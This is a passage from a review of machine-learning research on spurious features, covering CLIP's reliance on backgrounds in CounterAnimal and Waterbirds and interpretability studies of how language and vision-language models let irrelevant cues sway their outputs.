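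The ratio was at least 1 in every class of all four test sets, except in one run for one CelebA class. The class with the largest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups.

A wider spread can cause errors. If a group's values follow a bell curve whose centre is two standard deviations from the decision boundary, 2.3% fall on the wrong side. With the same centre and a standard deviation 1.5 times as large, 9.1% do. But the direction of greatest spread need not cross the boundary, and the spread may result from having few minority examples to learn from. The group with the largest eigenvalue was always a minority group, though not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

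### Image-text models on unusual backgrounds

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors. They can classify a new image without further training by comparing its vector with those of prompts such as "A photo of a flamingo" and picking the closest. These prompt vectors take the place of a trained last layer.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual tests overstate CLIP's robustness because researchers designed them around the failures of ImageNet classifiers. They built a test set, CounterAnimal, using photographs of 45 kinds of animal from a public nature site. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on the photographs. When the model's accuracy on an animal varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they kept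 the photographs with the best background as the "easy" group and those with the worst as the "hard" group. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

The table gives accuracy for some of the models they tested. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
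|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.75 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.90 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.85 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.92 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.83 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.70 |

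Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models and carefully filtered data reduce reliance on backgrounds, while more data alone does not. The drops in the table fit these conclusions, which Wang and colleagues report also hold for a measure that accounts for overall accuracy. However, the largest model makes less than half as many errors as the smallest on both the easy and the hard photographs, and it still makes nearly twice as many errors on the hard ones as on the easy ones. This looks more like better recognition of animals in general than a shift away from backgrounds.

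They also found ImageNet classifiers more robust than CLIP models, which contradicts earlier work. But the test set contains only cases where a CLIP model failed, so it is biased against CLIP, just as Spurious ImageNet is biased against the ImageNet networks that helped select its images. The advantage is also small between models of similar accuracy. ResNet-50 loses 15.4 points of accuracy, and the two CLIP models closest to it on easy photographs lose 16.0 and 17.6. *From What to How* (2025), by contrast, found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers on a test that included 50 of the spurious features from Neuhaus and colleagues, and larger CLIP models did better. CLIP did much worse when a class name was ambiguous, like "crane", or when the picture contained written words.

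### Are the hard photographs hard because of the background?

An animal on an unusual background may also be smaller, partly hidden or in an unusual pose. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by using a segmentation model to cut out the animal and place it on grey. If the background caused the whole drop on CounterAnimal, removing it should have closed the gap. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of it therefore remained, and Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs are partly just harder. (AlphaCLIP, a version that receives the mask as an extra input but still sees the background, barely improved, from 17.0 to 15.2.)

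The same test suggests that CLIP relies on backgrounds in Waterbirds. Without training on the task, ViT-L/14 scored 83.6% on the worst group, and a smaller CLIP model based on ResNet-50 scored 72.9%. With the background removed, they scored 96.0% and 92.5%. However, these scores are too high because Rubinstein and colleagues chose the candidate cut-out that gave the correct class the highest probability. When they chose without using the label, ViT-L/14 scored only 86.8%. On CounterAnimal, using the label made little difference, and the gap without it was 8.8 points.

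*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the related criticism that a drop in accuracy can reflect both reliance on backgrounds and confusion between similar classes. Two CLIP models with the same drop on CounterAnimal may therefore rely on backgrounds to very different degrees. The paper proposes COVAR, a test set that varies visual factors one at a time, and uses it to compare 18 CLIP models.

### Three explanations for the gains

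One explanation is that models trained on broader data learn the spurious object as a separate class or concept. Neuhaus and colleagues suggested this for ImageNet-21k, which has a class for bird feeders, and their scores on photographs of the spurious object alone support it. CLIP could learn the same distinction from captions, which can mention a feeder as well as a bird.

Naming the background in captions isn't always enough to make a model robust, though. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each shown on its own background colour about 80% of the time. The model was no more robust than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, whether the captions named only the object or the colour as well. They also proved, for a linear version of CLIP, that if the background is prominent enough and nearly always matches the caption, the model learns to match the background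 to the object's name and makes many errors when the two conflict.

Another explanation is that the network represents the genuine feature better. The results after DFR support this directly, most convincingly on the satellite images, which look unlike the photographs in ImageNet. But a good representation isn't sufficient. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), CLIP lost much of its robustness to spurious features when a linear layer trained on ImageNet replaced its class names. The image encoder stayed fixed, so part of CLIP's robustness must come from how the class names weight its features. Across the paper's 89 models, the largest gaps also tended to be on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that models of different sizes and designs pick up many of the same spurious features.

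The remaining explanation is that the test images resemble the pretraining data. This clearly applies to Waterbirds, since ImageNet-22k contains many of the species, but that overlap is also why the network represents the birds well. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this explanation for CLIP by removing images from a 200-million-image subset of LAION until the rest resembled the test set no more closely than ImageNet does. Accuracy fell by 11% of its original value on a set of sketches and by 6% on ImageNet-R, the two largest drops among six test sets. Similarity therefore explains only a small part of CLIP's performance on these test sets. But they mostly change the style of the image, so the result may not carry over to spurious objects and backgrounds.

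### Language models and cues they should ignore

LaBonte and colleagues' BERT results suggest that larger models can help with text, at least on MultiNLI, where none of the networks fitted the training set perfectly. Other experiments examined the internals of language models of a fixed size to test whether the output follows a spurious cue even when the model represents the genuine feature. This happened with the biographies of professors and nurses that Marks and colleagues used.

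*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) traced how a spurious cue reaches the output. It planted actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicted whether the review was positive. Early layers added information to the name. Attention heads, which copy information between words, then used it in later layers to change the prediction. The model began to form its prediction before it had processed the whole review. This explains how a name can override the rest of the text, but it doesn't establish whether the review's sentiment could still be decoded from the model.

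Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, measured a weaker form of reliance, in which a cue changes the model's confidence but not necessarily its answer. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, differing only in one detail that a computer algebra system confirmed can't affect the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also gives the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, gave the correct answer, 36 joules, in all four versions. But as the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03, so its probability fell to about 36% of its original value.

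Half of the 140 problems in the main comparison lowered the log-probability by at least 0.5 for Qwen, compared with 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The two models are almost the same size, so something else must explain the difference. A linear classifier on Qwen's hidden state predicted which problems would have this effect with an AUC of 0.760, but a classifier using only the model's uncertainty about the next word did nearly as well (0.727). On 20 strongly affected problems, switching off four attention heads in one layer removed almost all of the drop, while random changes of the same size removed 2% of it.

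In the floor-area example, the model got the answer right, so it must have used the mass and speed. Mishra and colleagues did not test whether the relevant quantities are still decodable when the model gets the answer wrong.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, directly compared what could be decoded from the internal activations of two vision-language models with what the models output. The models judged whether a worker on a building site was in danger from an excavator. The genuine feature is whether the worker stands inside the machine's operating zone, and the spurious one is that a worker and an excavator are both in the picture. Zhou made 355 pairs of images by placing the same worker near the machine and far from it in the same scene, then trained a linear classifier to tell near from far using the model's activations. Both images in a pair were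 assigned to either the training data or the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by remembering scenes.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Hazard" answers, worker near | 84.5% | 100% |
| "Hazard" answers, worker far | 74.1% | 100% |
| AUC for near against far, model's own score | 0.681 | 0.633 |
| AUC for near against far, classifier on activations | 0.824 | 0.913 |

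The activations therefore contain more information about the worker's position than the answers use. The score did respond to it, and was higher for the near image in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. To see why the answers were nevertheless wrong, Zhou wrote the score, the log-odds of "hazard", as

score = b + Δ·r + residual

where r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if far. A positive score means "hazard". For Qwen, b is 0.68 and Δ is 0.62, so an average far image already counts as a hazard. For InternVL, b is 8.03 and Δ only 1.03. The offset comes largely from the worker's presence. When Zhou removed the worker from the same scenes, Qwen called only 11% of them hazardous.

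The offset b is too high, which a stricter threshold could correct. Changing the threshold can't change the AUC, though, so the gap between 0.681 and 0.824 shows that the output also gives the worker's position too little weight. When Zhou made Qwen's decision depend on the linear classifier as well, the share of far images judged safe rose from 36% to 58% without missing more real hazards, which was better than changing the threshold alone. Like DFR, this correction uses labels for the genuine feature. Switching off attention heads or neurons did not remove the bias. The best single sparse feature barely distinguished near from far (0.548), so a person looking through sparse features one by one would probably not have found the worker's position.

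Part of what the classifier decodes may be how visible the worker is, which is an unintended cue. When asked directly, Qwen reported a visible worker in 69% of near images but only 55% of far ones.
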